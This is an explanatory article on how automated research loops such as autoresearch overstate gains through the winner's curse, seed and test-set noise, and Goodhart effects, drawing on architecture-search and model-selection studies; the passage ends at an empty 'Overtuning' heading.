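# Winner's curse and Goodhart effects in automated research loops that select on metrics

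## How an automated research loop chooses what to keep

An automated research loop is a program, usually built around a language model, that does research by trial and error. It repeatedly proposes a change to some code, model or method, tests and scores the changed version, and decides whether to keep it. Each version it scores is called a candidate. Engineers have long used automatic search to choose a machine-learning system's settings, such as how fast it learns. By 2026, a language model could also rewrite the code, and one person with one graphics processor could leave it running overnight.

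The score comes from a metric that a computer can calculate without human judgement. Every score contains some luck, and the highest of many scores is likely to be a lucky one, so it tends to overstate how good the winning candidate is. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The metric is also only a stand-in for the target, which is what the researchers want. A loop that selects strongly on the metric will favour candidates that score well for reasons unrelated to the target, and the link between the two can weaken or even reverse. This is a Goodhart effect, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. People who tune models by hand run into both problems too, but they rarely try hundreds of candidates in a weekend, and they usually inspect the ones they keep.

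### Autoresearch

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released a small, simple example of such a loop, *autoresearch*, in March 2026. Karpathy (2026) describes the idea as giving an AI agent a small but real language-model training setup and letting it experiment overnight. The setup has three main files. The first prepares the data and holds the evaluation code, and the agent may not change it. The second is the training script, which contains the model and its training procedure, and the agent may change anything in it. The third contains instructions that the human writes in ordinary English.

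In each round, the agent edits the training script to try an idea and saves the edit as a snapshot. It then runs the script, which trains a model for exactly five minutes, regardless of how the edit changed the model's size or speed. The evaluation code then prints a score. If the score beats the best so far, the agent keeps the snapshot and starts the next round from it. If the score is equal or worse, the agent restores the previous snapshot and tries something else. The loop runs about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 in a night.

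This keep-if-better rule compares one run with one earlier run and requires no minimum margin or repeat. OpenAI set a stricter rule for a contest that also scores small language models this way. A new record must beat the old one by at least 0.005 nats (about 0.0072 bits per byte, the unit autoresearch uses), and the entrant must supply enough runs to show the improvement at p < 0.01. This means, roughly, that luck alone would produce a result that good less than one time in a hundred.

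Bits per byte measures how well a model predicts text it did not train on. A language model reads text in chunks called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next token. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, in units called nats. The documentation for nanochat, the larger Karpathy project from which autoresearch takes its training code, gives the formula:

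bits per byte = total loss in nats / (ln 2 × total bytes of text)

Dividing by ln 2 converts nats to bits. Dividing by bytes rather than tokens keeps the comparison fair when an edit changes the tokenization, since a model with longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions. Lower scores are better. A model that gave all 256 possible bytes equal probability would score 8, and one that gave each correct byte a probability of one half would score 1. VentureBeat reported an overnight session in which Karpathy's agent ran 126 experiments and lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697. This means the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct bytes rose from 50.1% to 51.1%. Because the gains are small, the amount of noise in the scores matters a lot.

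Karpathy's best-known run lasted two days. According to VentureBeat's account of his post about it, the agent tried about 700 changes to a 12-layer model and found about 20 that helped, or roughly 3%, on a project he had believed was already well tuned. Fortune (2026) gives the same counts.

Karpathy used a larger model to retest the changes that autoresearch had kept. nanochat's *Leaderboard*, his log of the fastest ways to train a model to the level of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, gives the result in its entry for 9 March 2026. A private version of autoresearch had found all of the improvements on a 12-layer model, and Karpathy applied them to a 24-layer one. Training time fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, the 11% speed-up that the press reported. Most of the saving came from training on less text, because the changes let Karpathy cut the number of training tokens per model parameter from 9.5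 to 8.7, about 8%, and still reach GPT-2's level.

The 11% depends on reaching a score of 0.256525 on CORE, a metric that combines 22 tests of language and knowledge, and scores vary between identical runs. For the previous record, Karpathy ran the same command seven times and got CORE scores from 0.25119 to 0.26765. The mean, 0.25714, was above the threshold, but three of the seven runs fell below it, so a single run could have either passed or failed. The standard deviation (the typical distance of a run from the mean) was about 0.005, some eight times the margin by which the mean passed.

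The evidence for the autoresearch entry is stronger. Its five runs have a mean of 0.2690, which is 0.012 above the earlier mean. If those five varied about as much as the seven did, the gap is around four standard errors, far more than luck would plausibly produce. So the package of changes improved the larger model, at least as measured by CORE. It is less clear that each of the 20 changes helped. VentureBeat describes them as additive and says they transferred perfectly, but the log gives a time only for the whole package, which could have passed the same retest with fifteen real improvements and five flukes.

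### Data splits, seeds and sampling error

Naming the kinds of data a loop may use makes it easier to explain what went right in that retest and what can go wrong without one. Suppose a company wants a better spam filter and has 20,000 emails that people have labeled as spam or not spam.

The company might use 14,000 of the emails as training data. A filter's score on these means little, because the filter could have memorised them. Another 2,000 form the search set. The loop scores every candidate on these emails and uses the scores to decide what to try next. (Many papers call this the validation set, though some use that name for other things.) A further 2,000 form the selection set, which is not used until the search has ended. If the loop finishes with ten promising filters, the company scores all ten on the selection set and picks one. The last 2,000 are the final test set, which has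 influenced neither the search nor the choice. The company uses it once, to find out how good the chosen filter is. If the company dislikes the result and picks another filter, those emails have become a selection set and it needs new ones for the final test.

Public autoresearch has only training data and a search set, so the score it reports after an overnight run is the same score it used to choose what to keep.

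The loop also reuses the search set from one round to the next. On simonpure's Hacker News thread about autoresearch, a reader asked how the project differed from ordinary automatic tuning. Karpathy answered that the agent can change the code arbitrarily, though he granted that many of its changes did just tune existing settings. He added that the agent works in sequence, so it can home in on a good setting where older methods would try a whole grid at once. Working in sequence saves computing time, but it also makes each new idea depend on earlier scores on the same data, a practice known as adaptive reuse. Over many rounds, the candidates can come to suit the quirks of that data.

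Sampling error comes from which examples happen to end up in the test set. Suppose a filter would sort exactly 90% of emails correctly if the company could test it on an endless supply. On 2,000 emails, its score will land between about 89.3% and 90.7% two times in three. On 200 emails, the same range runs from about 88% to 92%. Some of this error cancels when two filters are tested on the same emails, since an easy batch raises both scores. The rest remains because the filters will disagree on some emails, and chance determines which of those are in the set.

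The seed is a different source of luck. Training a model involves random choices, such as the starting values of its weights and the order in which it sees the data, and the seed is the number that fixes them. The same script might give a filter that scores 90.4% with seed 1 and 89.8% with seed 2. Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, measured this effect on his own small language model. He had tried a series of changes, the best of which improved the model by only 2% and another by 0.3%, and he trained seven more models to find out whether some or all of the gains were noise. The random starting weights affected the results quite a lot, while the randomness in the rest of training had little effect. Fixing the seed does not always remove the noise. Karpathy attributed the spread in his seven identical runs to training that was "mildly non-deterministic".

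Autoresearch has kept a change of random seed as an improvement. A commenter on the Hacker News thread noticed that the last "Kept Improvement" in Karpathy's chart was labeled "random seed 42 -> 137". The agent had changed nothing of substance, but the rule kept the change because the score improved.

### Two gaps between the score and the target

A candidate's population score is the average score it would get across random seeds on unlimited fresh data from the same source. Switching to a new seed cannot change that average, so the improvement in the chart was only in the measured score.

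The population score splits the total error of a measured score into two parts:

measured score − target = (measured score − population score) + (population score − target)

As algebra this is trivial, since it only subtracts the population score and adds it back. But the two brackets have different causes and call for different remedies. The first gap comes from noise and from reuse of data, and the winner's curse belongs here. The second comes from the metric itself, and it would remain even if the company had endless data and could average over every seed. Goodhart effects belong here. (The formula treats the target as a number on the metric's own scale. Often nobody can supply that number, and then the second gap is just as real but much harder to measure. For a metric such as bits per byte, where lower is better, a flattering error is a negative one.)

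In the spam filter example, the winning candidate scores 93% on the search set, and its population score is 91.5%. The company cares about how the filter will do next year, after the spammers have changed their habits. Suppose it will score 88% then. The search score overstates that target by 5 points, with 1.5 from the first gap and 3.5 from the second. A final test set from the same months would give a figure near 91.5% and so expose the first gap, but it would not expose the second, even with a thousand times as many emails.

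In autoresearch, the second gap arises because the metric measures a small model after five minutes of training, while the target is presumably a better way to train larger models for longer. The best batch size, the amount of text a model processes between updates to its weights, can differ between these settings. A developer who wrote about his own autoresearch run for O'Reilly found that halving the batch size gave the largest single improvement, because smaller batches fit more updates into the five minutes. Karpathy's log records a change in the other direction. He had tuned nanochat's batch size on a 12-layer model, then found that a 26-layer model did better with a batch twice as big. Both results may be real, since the best batch size can change with scale, and repeating the small-scale runs any number of times would not reveal that change.

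Karpathy's retest on the 24-layer model therefore did more than a final test set would have. The five fresh runs guarded against luck, and using a different model size and metric partly guarded against a gain that existed only in five-minute runs. CORE is still a proxy, because people don't train language models to pass its 22 tests.

The retest was also a person's decision, and the public loop has no corresponding step, so both gaps affect whether humans can leave the process. A researcher who sees a surprising gain tends to distrust it and check further. Thomas trained seven extra models because his gains looked too small to believe. Karpathy stopped shortening the training run at 8.7 tokens per parameter because the validation loss left very little room to go further, although CORE left plenty. When someone submits an improvement to nanochat, he weighs the gain against how much it bloats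 the code and how esoteric it seems. The O'Reilly developer's agent ran 40 experiments and kept nine. For about four hours, another program on the machine was silently resetting one of the learning rates before each run, while the agent kept proposing ideas and logging plausible numbers. The developer found the fault only when progress stalled and he read the logs. A keep-if-better rule contains none of these checks. Some are easy to write as rules, as OpenAI's contest did with its margin and p-value, but those mostly concern the first gap. It is much harder to write a rule for noticing that a real gain on the metric is irrelevant to the goal.

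## Why the best of many noisy scores overstates the gain

A test can be unbiased for every candidate and still overstate the winner's value on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) proves this for decisions in general. Suppose someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors would average out to zero if the person repeated the analysis many times. The chosen option should still turn out worse than estimated on average, because an option is more likely to come top when its error happens to be positive.

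The older name, winner's curse, comes from bidding. When firms bid for a contract using rough estimates of its cost, the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the cost and may lose money. Andrew Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, writes that the optimizer's curse and the winner's curse have a similar mathematical structure. He adds that the person's choice need not be bad, but it is a mistake to believe the estimate that came with it.

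Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The winner is the candidate with the highest measured score, and the best candidate is the one with the highest population score. The winner's measured score is at least as high as the best candidate's, and its population score is no higher. So the winner's error (measured score minus population score) is at least as large as the best candidate's error. Noise doesn't affect which candidate is best, so the best candidate's error averages zero, and the winner's error must average zero or more. If noise ever makes a different candidate the winner, that average is above zero. The proof does not assume that the errors are normally distributed or independent.

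The size of the effect depends on how many candidates there are and how much they differ. Smith and Winkler start with three options of equal value, whose estimates have independent, normally distributed noise with the same standard deviation. The highest of the three estimates exceeds the true value by 0.85 standard deviations on average. The expected excess is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. This number, m(N), is the expected maximum of N independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. (The maximum falls below a given value only if all N draws do, so its cumulative probability is that of a single draw raised to the power N.) m(N) grows slowly, from about 2 at N = 30 to about 2.51 at N = 100 and about 3.24 at N = 1,000.

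The expected disappointment is largest when the options are equally good, because only noise separates their scores. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options whose true values lie an equal step apart. An error made the published disappointments too small, and Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, gives the right ones. When the step equals the noise standard deviation, the person picks the truly best option 73% of the time, but the expected disappointment is still 0.54 noise standard deviations, where the original paper had 0.22. At twice that step it is 0.21, where the paper had 0.05. The curse fades as the real differences grow, but much more slowly than readers of the original paper would have thought.

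### How much of a measured gain is real

Nobody running a research loop knows how far apart the candidates truly are, so it helps to treat their true gains as random too. Suppose a loop tries N changes. Their true gains in population score follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation t, the true spread, and each measurement adds independent noise with standard deviation s. Measured gains then have a standard deviation of √(t² + s²), so on average the winner shows

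measured gain = m(N) × √(t² + s²)

The true spread supplies t² of the total variance, and in this model the same fraction of any measured gain is real on average. Multiplying by t² / (t² + s²) gives

real gain = m(N) × t² / √(t² + s²)

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, identify this as the breeder's equation from genetics, which predicts how much of the advantage of selected parents will appear in their offspring. With noise of one point (s = 1), the two formulas give these figures, in points:

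| Changes tried | Measured gain, t = 1 | Real gain, t = 1 | Measured gain, t = 0.25 | Real gain, t = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.59 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.59 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.34 | 0.20 |

If the changes' true effects vary as much as the noise does, the best of 100 appears to gain 3.55 points, but its true gain is 1.77. If they vary a quarter as much, the best of 100 still appears to gain about 2.6 points, but its true gain is only 0.15. A researcher who saw only the measured gains would think the second loop was nearly as successful as the first.

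The real share, t² / (t² + s²), is the same in every row: 50% when t is 1 and about 6% when t is 0.25. Trying more changes raises the measured and the real gain in proportion, so a long search does not make the winning score less trustworthy as a percentage, although the overstatement in points does grow. The share depends on the true spread, and this tends to shrink as a loop uses up the large improvements. Ji and Ding (2026), in *Rehearse*, analysed public logs from AutoSOTA, a system that takes the code behind published machine-learning papers and tries to improve its results. In the first two iterations 70% of changes helped, with a mean gain of 3.6%. From the sixth iteration on, 43% helped, and their mean gain was 0.3%. If the true spread fell twelvefold in the same way, from 1 point to a twelfth of a point, while the noise stayed at 1, the real share would drop from 50% to under 1%.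 (The logs count a change as helpful if its measured score beat the current one, so some of the late successes may themselves be luck.)

Hu and Tang tested the formula by having small Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by type. The models produced four rewrites at a time, and each rewrite was scored on 600 held-out items. Hu and Tang then split the 600 items at random, picked the best rewrite on one part, and measured how much of its advantage over the average rewrite remained on the other. When they picked on 16 items, between 1% and 51% of the advantage was real, depending on the model and task. Across selection sets of 8 to 256 items, the normal-distribution formula's estimate of the real share was off by about 6 percentage points on average. The formula overestimated the share when a few rewrites scored extremely badly, because such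 rewrites widen the true spread without making the top candidates any better. Using the actual distribution of effects instead of a normal one cut the error to about 3 points.

Picking the highest score is still the best choice if all scores are equally noisy, because a higher score then means a higher expected population score. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) compares eight rules for deciding when a self-improving agent should adopt a change. The simplest rule takes the best measured candidate from each batch. In three of the thirty runs, 6 of its 35 promotions were false. Yet over all thirty runs, it raised the agent's held-out performance by an average of 7.04 points, the most of the eight rules.

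But the formulas assume that the average change has no effect, and in practice it may make things worse. In Hu and Tang's runs, after the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the version they would replace. Suppose changes lower the score by one point on average, their true effects have a spread of 0.25, and the noise is 1. The best-scoring of 100 changes would then show a gain of about 1.6 points but have a true loss of about 0.85, and a loop that keeps any change with a positive measured gain would keep it.

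### Unequal noise and shared errors

When some candidates' scores are noisier than others, the top scorer may not be the best choice. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with boxes of coins. One box is labeled 50, and its label is exact. Nine others have labels that can be off by up to 19 coins either way, and the highest of these labels is 60. All nine actually hold 45 coins, so choosing the box labeled 60 yields five fewer coins than choosing the box labeled 50.

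The same thing can happen in a loop. Suppose 100 changes are all useless, but ten make training erratic, so their scores are twice as noisy as those of the other 90. The best score among the ten will average about 3.1 (twice m(10)), and the best among the 90 about 2.5. One of the ten will have the top score overall about two times in three.

Noise does vary this much between training scripts. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026), a paper on prize contests for improving code, measured standard deviations from 0.011 to 0.112 bits per byte among its own recipes for training a small language model, a tenfold range. In such a contest, the submitted code determines how noisy its own runs are. The paper calculates that, under one design that pays for measured gains, a change with a true gain of 0.020 bits per byte would earn 42% more on average if its runs were twice as noisy, while a change worth 0.060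 would earn 9% less. An automated loop that keeps the highest scores favours noisy candidates in much the same way, even without a prize, especially once the real gains are small.

Errors that all candidates share reduce the overstatement. Smith and Winkler give an example with two options of equal value, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the chosen estimate is too high 75% of the time. If the errors always match, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the chosen estimate is right on average.

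Candidates in a loop usually face the same test items, so they share much of the noise in their scores, and this shared noise does little to change their order. Hu and Tang split the noise in a measured gain into a part shared by all candidates in a round and a part specific to each. The specific part made up roughly half of the variance (44% to 60%), and only its variance should be used as s² in the formulas. With 100 changes, a true spread of 1 and total noise of 1, treating half the noise variance as shared cuts the expected overstatement from 1.77 points to about 1.02. The real gain also rises, from 1.77 to about 2.05, because the loop picks more accurately.

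The shared part averages to zero only over many freshly drawn test sets, so on any single test set it can still raise or lower the reported gain by the same amount for every candidate.

### False records and lucky incumbents

A keep-if-better loop selects at every round, because it compares each new candidate with the incumbent, the version it currently holds as the best. *Who Moved the Frontier?* gives the overstatement for a single comparison. If s is now the noise in the measured gain and the rule accepts any change that beats the incumbent by at least some margin, an accepted change looks better than it is by

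overstatement = s × φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)), where z = (margin − true gain) / s

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area under the curve to the left of z. With no margin, a useless change that is accepted appears to gain an average of 0.8 noise standard deviations. Hu and Tang calculate what happens when a change does harm equal to one noise standard deviation. It passes about 16% of the time, and when it does, its score is too high by an average of 1.53 standard deviations, so a loss of 1 appears as a gain of 0.53.

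A stricter margin lets fewer bad changes through, but the scores of those that pass still overstate the gain. With a margin of two noise standard deviations, only about 2% of useless changes pass, and those appear to gain 2.4 standard deviations on average. In a simulated contest in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, the runs used to decide acceptance showed a total gain of 6.97 bits per byte, but the true gain from the accepted changes was 3.19.

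Over many rounds, even a loop that never finds anything will report progress. Suppose every change is useless and every score is an independent draw from the same distribution, starting with the baseline's. The second score beats the first with probability 1/2. The third is the highest so far with probability 1/3, and the kth with probability 1/k, since each of the k scores is equally likely to be the highest. Among N scores, the expected number of records is therefore

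1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N ≈ ln N + 0.58

A loop that tests 700 useless changes after a baseline sets about 7.1 records, including the baseline. It would report about six improvements, give or take two or three, none of them real. About four would come in the first 100 rounds and two in the next 600. On a chart, this would look much like a research project with quick early wins and diminishing returns.

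Karpathy's two-day autoresearch run tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, clearly more than luck alone would usually produce. As a baseline, the formula gives about six false records for a loop in which nothing works, but the number among these 20 could be different. It could be lower, because most changes to a well-tuned script probably hurt, and a harmful change needs more luck to set a record. It could also be higher, because a large real improvement can set a record with only ordinary luck, and useless changes tried afterwards then have only that luck to beat.

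Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026), in *AutoScientists*, measured a seed noise of about 0.0007 bits per byte in the autoresearch setting. At that noise level, 126 useless changes would lower the best score by about 0.0018 by luck alone. Karpathy's overnight session of 126 experiments lowered it by 0.0282. Luck could hardly explain a drop of that size, though it could explain some of the small steps within it.

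The expected number of false records is only six because the loop stores its best score and never reruns the incumbent. If it reran the incumbent for every comparison, a useless change would win half the time, producing about 350 false improvements in 700 rounds. *Who Moved the Frontier?* tested this with a change that only renamed a variable. The change passed 8 of 20 single-run comparisons against fresh baseline runs.

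Storing the record keeps out useful changes as well as useless ones. After 100 useless changes, the stored score contains about 2.5 noise standard deviations of luck. A new change with a true gain of one standard deviation then needs at least 1.5 standard deviations of luck to win, which happens about 7% of the time. If the loop compared it with the incumbent's population score instead, the same change would pass 84% of the time. A change with a true gain of two standard deviations would pass 31% of the time instead of 98%. The loop discards these improvements and may record the ideas behind them as failures.

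Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in, and their data are consistent with it. The error in a measured gain equals the candidate's error minus the incumbent's, so a lucky incumbent makes later gains look smaller. With 16 test items, changes that replaced an already selected incumbent overstated their gains by 5.2 points on average, compared with 9.7 from the formula for a fresh test set. It is less clear whether this made them miss real improvements. About 14% of the late rewrites had positive effects of up to 1.8 points, and almost none of these beat the incumbent, but effects that small are also within the error of the held-out measurement.

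Gao and colleagues call the result of a false promotion "champion pollution", because every later change is then compared with a corrupted baseline. One of their experiments shows how hard this is to distinguish from a shortage of good ideas. They started plain autoresearch from a script that had scored 0.9777 (lower is better) after 50 earlier experiments. It accepted none of its next 100 changes, and the best of them scored 0.9783, less than one seed standard deviation short. The starting score was probably somewhat lucky, since it had itself been selected. Even so, if the 100 changes had had no effect, the best of them should have beaten the script's expected score by about 2.5 standard deviations and would quite likely have beaten 0.9777 as well. Most of the changes were therefore probably harmful. Their own multi-agent system accepted seven changes from the same start, the first of which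 the plain loop never proposed. However, one of the seven was a recalibration of the starting script against the noise.

### Seed noise and test-item noise

So far s has combined seed noise with the sampling error that comes from the test items, or test-item noise. The two respond to different remedies. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents trained to act in small grid-world maps, separates them by training each design with 30 seeds and testing it on many maps. It divides the variance of scores into four parts: some seeds give better agents, some maps are harder for everyone, some seeds suit particular maps, and the same agent can get different results on the same map. For an average over several seeds and maps, with several repeats of each pairing, these combine as

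variance = seed / seeds + map / maps + seed-by-map / (seeds × maps) + repeat / (seeds × maps × repeats)

where each numerator is the variance from that source. With one seed, the first term stays at full size however many maps the researchers add.

In language-model training, variation between seeds can account for nearly all the noise in a score. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports how much the validation loss of a 50-million-parameter model varied between seeds. The total standard deviation was 0.0027, and it was still 0.00267 after subtracting the estimated noise from the finite validation set, so a larger validation set would have made almost no difference. On benchmarks with fewer items, sampling error makes up more of the noise, but seeds still matter. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a model repeatedly with the same recipe and data,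 and found training variance roughly twice as large as the sampling error that papers usually quote. By contrast, Hu and Tang's loops edit a model's instructions without retraining it, so seeds add very little noise, and most of it comes from the test set, which has only 16 items.

This affects the winner's curse as well as the error bars. Candidates tested on the same items share much of their test-item noise but little or none of their seed noise, so seed noise does more to decide which one wins than the same amount of test-item noise. Giving every candidate the same seed number doesn't help much, because once an edit changes the calculation, the run can drift to a different result as if it had a new seed. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained five 300-million-parameter models with different starting weights and different data order, and the standard deviation of the loss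 was 0.0082. Varying only the starting weights gave 0.0076, and varying only the data order gave 0.0072. Either source alone produces most of the variation, so the two don't add up in the usual way. Five runs are too few to rank sources this close, and the answer may depend on the model, since the starting weights dominated on Thomas's model.

*Signal and Noise* (2025) measures seed noise by training several models with one configuration, averaging each model's scores over its last few checkpoints (saved versions from the end of training), and taking the standard deviation across models. Because this takes extra compute, researchers have tried to estimate the noise without repeated runs. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026), which switched features of small language models on and off in combination, first estimated the noise at 0.0102 nats from a single seed by assuming that most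 of the switches had no real effect. Repeated runs then gave 0.0036 nats, so the first estimate would have hidden real effects about two or three times the size of the measured noise.

Underestimating the noise is the greater danger when a loop has already picked its winner. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a detector of fake medical images that learns from its own mistakes over 20 rounds. One configuration scored 87.0, the best single result in the study. Two more runs of the same configuration, each learning from a fresh stream of examples, scored 76.5 and 74.5. The paper reports that the average of all three, 79.3, is statistically indistinguishable from a control that did no learning. That average includes the 87.0 run that drew attention to the configuration. The two fresh runs alone average 75.5, about four points below the control.

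## What architecture search and hyperparameter search found

Hyperparameter search and neural architecture search are older kinds of automatic search that follow the same loop. In hyperparameter search, a program tries different values for a model's hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate, and keeps the values that score best on held-out data. In neural architecture search, the settings specify which operations the network performs and how they connect. In both, a person had to define the options in advance. One popular set of options allowed more than 10^18 networks, but the program could not add to it.

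The first architecture searches trained each candidate in full, which could take thousands of GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day). Methods that needed less computation followed, and by 2020 researchers had written more than 300 papers on architecture search. Two studies from 2019 checked how much the search itself had contributed to the results.

### Random search as a baseline

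Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, compared two leading methods, ENAS and DARTS, with random search. They drew architectures at random, trained them all briefly, gave the best quarter four times as much training, and repeated the cut until few were left. The random baselines in the ENAS and DARTS papers were weak. The ENAS baseline was a single random architecture, and the DARTS baseline used 8 on one benchmark and 24 on the other. Li and Talwalkar tried over 300 on the first of these benchmarks and over 700 on the second, using about as much computing time as DARTS needed.

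They also combined random search with weight sharing, which ENAS and DARTS use as well. Weight sharing trains one set of weights for all the candidates and uses it to score each one, which takes much less compute than training each candidate from scratch.

The two benchmarks were Penn Treebank, a collection of English text, and CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The score on Penn Treebank is perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token in nats. Lower scores are better on both benchmarks.

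| Method | Penn Treebank perplexity | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|
| ENAS, as published | 56.3 | 2.89% |
| DARTS, as published | 55.7 | 2.76% (average over seeds) |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% (average of ten seeds), 2.85% (best seed) |
| Random search with weight sharing | 55.5 | 2.85% (average of ten seeds) |
| The same, searched again with new seeds | 56.5 | 2.86% to 3.00% (five more searches) |

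Random search came close to the specialised methods, and with weight sharing it beat the published DARTS result on Penn Treebank. But a second search with new seeds gave a perplexity of 56.5, one point worse than the first and worse than the published results for both DARTS and ENAS. Those two results differed by only 0.6, so one search per method could not have ranked them reliably.

Li and Talwalkar point out that their best seed on CIFAR-10 had an error of 2.85%, beating ENAS's 2.89%. Their ten seeds averaged 3.03%, worse than ENAS's figure, with a standard deviation of 0.13 points. The best of ten equally good runs should come out about 1.54 standard deviations better than average, at 2.83%, so luck alone explains the 2.85%. Without an average for ENAS, we can't tell how lucky its 2.89% was.

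They also used CIFAR-10 test error to choose the best of four weight-sharing searches, then retrained the winner with ten seeds. Retraining removed the advantage of a lucky training run, but the winner's test error could still be flattering because the same test images had been used to select it.

Li and Talwalkar trained ENAS's published architecture with its published code and could not match the reported perplexity of 56.3. The DARTS team had trained the same architecture with its own code and got 58.6. The ENAS team later released new code and said its results matched, but Li and Talwalkar had not checked them. Of 12 architecture-search papers published at the main machine-learning conferences since 2018, six came with their search code and none with their random seeds, so nobody could repeat any of them exactly. Most reported only the best architecture, presumably from a single search.

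Short training runs could also give misleading rankings. Li and Talwalkar ran DARTS four times and retrained the four architectures it found. The one that ranked first after 100 passes through the data ranked last after 600. A similar problem could affect autoresearch, which scores a training script on its first five minutes.

### Gains credited to the wrong cause

Even a reproducible result may be little evidence of how well the search works. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*, tested eight search methods on five image datasets. For each method, they ran the search eight times and also drew eight random architectures from the same search space. They trained both groups with the method's own training procedure and compared average accuracies. The searched architectures did worse than the random ones in 13 of the 40 comparisons. On CIFAR-10, the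 largest gain over random sampling was 0.69 percentage points.

They then took eight random architectures from the DARTS search space and varied the training instead. The full training recipe, which included tricks such as blanking out patches of the training images, widening the network, and training for 1,500 epochs instead of 600, raised accuracy by over 3 points compared with the plainest recipe. The best of the eight architectures reached 98.15%, only 0.25 points below the best published result of the time. Many papers had introduced a new search method and a better recipe together, so readers could credit the search with gains that came mostly from the training.

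Crediting an architecture with a gain that came from its training recipe is a different error from the winner's curse. A lucky gain shrinks when someone repeats the run with new seeds and fresh data, but a gain from a better recipe remains, because it is real and only the explanation is wrong. Detecting this error requires training a randomly chosen architecture with the same recipe.

Yang and colleagues give enough data to estimate the size of both effects. They trained 214 random architectures from the DARTS search space, whose accuracies had a mean of 97.03% and a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The best scored 97.56%. They also trained 32 architectures with two different seeds each, and accuracy differed between seeds by 0.13 points on average, which implies seed noise of about 0.12 points in a single run. By the formula for the real share of a gain, about three quarters of the best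 architecture's 0.53-point lead over the mean was real, or roughly 0.4 points, and the other 0.13 points came from luck. This estimate leaves out luck in the choice of test images. Both amounts are small compared with the 3 points from training.

Yang and colleagues found that changing the random seed reversed the order of about a quarter of pairs of architectures. They also changed the depth of the networks, because many methods search with shallow networks and then build deep ones. This reversed about 23% of pairs, no more than a new seed did, so their evidence that depth alters the ranking may be mostly seed noise.

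Lindauer and Hutter (2019), in *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search*, proposed 14 practices in response to problems like these. Against luck, they recommend repeating each search with several seeds and reporting the spread. Several of the others help to assign credit correctly:

- Compare methods on the same data, with the same menu of architectures and the same training code.
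- Remove components one at a time to see which of them matter (an ablation study).
- Report how well an average architecture from the menu does (random sampling), and how well the best of many does when random search gets the same computing time.

Lindauer and Hutter also want researchers to release their code, even if it is untidy, and to report the total time needed to get a result, including any tuning a method needs before it works on a new dataset. For researchers who lack the compute for many repeats, they suggest precomputed benchmarks such as NAS-Bench-101, which lists the results of 423,000 architectures so that a search can look up a score instead of training a network.

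They also warn that the field risked overfitting its methods to CIFAR-10 and Penn Treebank, because it had tested almost everything on those two datasets. Consistent with this, Yang and colleagues found that the search methods, which their designers had mostly tuned on CIFAR-10, were more erratic on the other four datasets.

### Overfitting the selection criterion

Searching for longer can also make a model worse. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed this with artificial data, for which they could calculate each model's true error. They generated 1,000 datasets of 64 examples and tuned a classifier on each, using four-fold cross-validation as the score. This method trains on three quarters of the data and tests on the rest, repeats until each quarter has been the test set once, and averages the results.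 The cross-validation error kept falling throughout the tuning, but the true error fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, because the later steps fitted the settings to quirks of the 64 examples.

Cawley and Talbot explain this by splitting the expected squared error of a score into two parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance

A score's bias is how far it is off on average over many datasets, and its variance is how much it changes from one dataset to another. A bias that is the same for every candidate doesn't affect which one is chosen, since adding a point to every score leaves the same candidate on top. Variance can put a different candidate on top. A biased score with low variance may therefore be better for choosing a candidate than an unbiased score with high variance, although it would be a poor estimate to publish.

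Tuning more settings can increase test error. Cawley and Talbot compared two versions of the classifier on 13 benchmark datasets, one with a single scale for all the input features and one with a separate scale for each. The flexible version can match the simple one exactly, so with perfect tuning it would never do worse. It got the better selection score on 11 of the 13 datasets but the higher test error on 10. On the heart dataset, with 170 training examples, using separate scales improved the selection score from 42.6 to 37.0 (lower is better) but raised the test error from 16.7% to 22.8%. The extra scales probably add many more bad candidates than good ones, and selecting on a noisy score will sometimes pick a bad one.

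The reported results can also mislead. Some researchers tuned the settings once on all their data and then cross-validated the tuned model. This understated the error on all 13 datasets, by 1.19 points on a breast cancer dataset, and the bias was often as large as the typical difference between competing algorithms. Repeating the tuning inside each fold avoids this bias. Another common shortcut was to tune on the first five splits of a dataset and use the median settings for the rest. On the heart dataset, this lowered one classifier's measured error by 1.01 points and another's by only 0.27. A flawed procedure can therefore bias a comparison even when it is applied to every method, because methods that overfit more can gain more from it.

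### Overtuning

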